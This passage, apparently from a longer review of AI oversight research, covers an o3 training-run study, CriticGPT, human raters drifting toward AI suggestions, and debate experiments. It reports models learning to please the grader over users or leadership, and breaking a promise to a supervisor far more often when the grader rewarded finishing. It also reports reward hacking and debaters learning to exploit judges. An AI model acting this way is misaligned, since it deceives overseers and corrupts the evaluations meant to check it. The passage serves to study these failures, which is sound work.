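A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In tests on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, the method usually identified which one each model was trained to please.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other.

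Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. Depending on the documents, it had learned either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
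|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. Penalising a lie during training may therefore teach a model to be honest, or only that this grader penalises lies. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern but don't test whether such corrections carry over to new situations.

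The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that wouldn't easily explain why the grader's influence grew so much more than the others' did. The released o3 had safety training, so these percentages don't describe what its users encountered.

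### CriticGPT and the search for bugs

Raters need to notice errors to rate well, and a language model can help by pointing them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes suspicious passages and explains what is wrong with each.

CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF, so its raters could have overlooked errors too. To reduce this risk, OpenAI had contractors insert a subtle bug into a piece of code and describe it before they ranked several critiques of that code. The contractors knew about one real error, so they could easily see which critiques had missed it. A version trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

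CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred its critiques to those written by people 63% of the time. But it also invented bugs and complained about trivial points more often than people did. Giving contractors its critique as a starting point produced a compromise:

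| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | Fewer than CriticGPT alone |

The contractors kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added their own. This made the critiques more reliable, but the contractors were likely to miss any bug that CriticGPT had missed.

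Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more invented ones. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

**total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised**

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training. In the accuracy formula, a longer critique should raise d, but the bugs it invents could also raise f, which here is the chance of marking down something that was right.

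CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, other people reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second person lowered the rating substantially in only 6% of cases. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because a confident critique persuaded them. Still, the result suggests that a single rater misses many serious errors.

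McAleese and colleagues assumed that better error detection would lead to better models. Because of the cost, they didn't test this by training a model on the improved ratings. They warned that critics could also introduce new, consistent biases.

### When help pulls raters towards the model

Later work gives some reason for that worry. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. Participants who saw a language model's suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade models, the models scored much higher than against labels from people working alone, which developers could easily mistake for real progress.

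*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a similar result from a much smaller exercise. Four reviewers who received the same AI-written critique of a scientific paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, but raters who rely on the same AI critic may all repeat its mistakes.

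Debate is an attempt to avoid relying on one critic. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. In Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again:

| Help from the model | Correct before | Correct after |
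|---|---|---|
| Debate between two copies | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the adviser made no measurable difference. The second result is unsurprising because the researchers had the adviser argue for each statement in turn, so people who simply believed it would have been right about half the time.

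The benefit of debate is less certain than the first row suggests. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain could come from people giving up a mistaken belief and then guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. Two other groups also read debates, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. They then discussed the debates, which added almost nothing. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after reading debates, which is better evidence of a modest benefit.

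Earlier results were mixed too. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text, and others in which debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters lacked that extra access.

Debate was also unreliable when Carro and colleagues replaced the human judge with a weaker model, a cheaper way to produce ratings for training. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

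A few researchers have begun to test the step that the CriticGPT study left out, by training models on the outcome of debates. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI ratings. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing what the developers intended. In another experiment, by Wells and colleagues, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.
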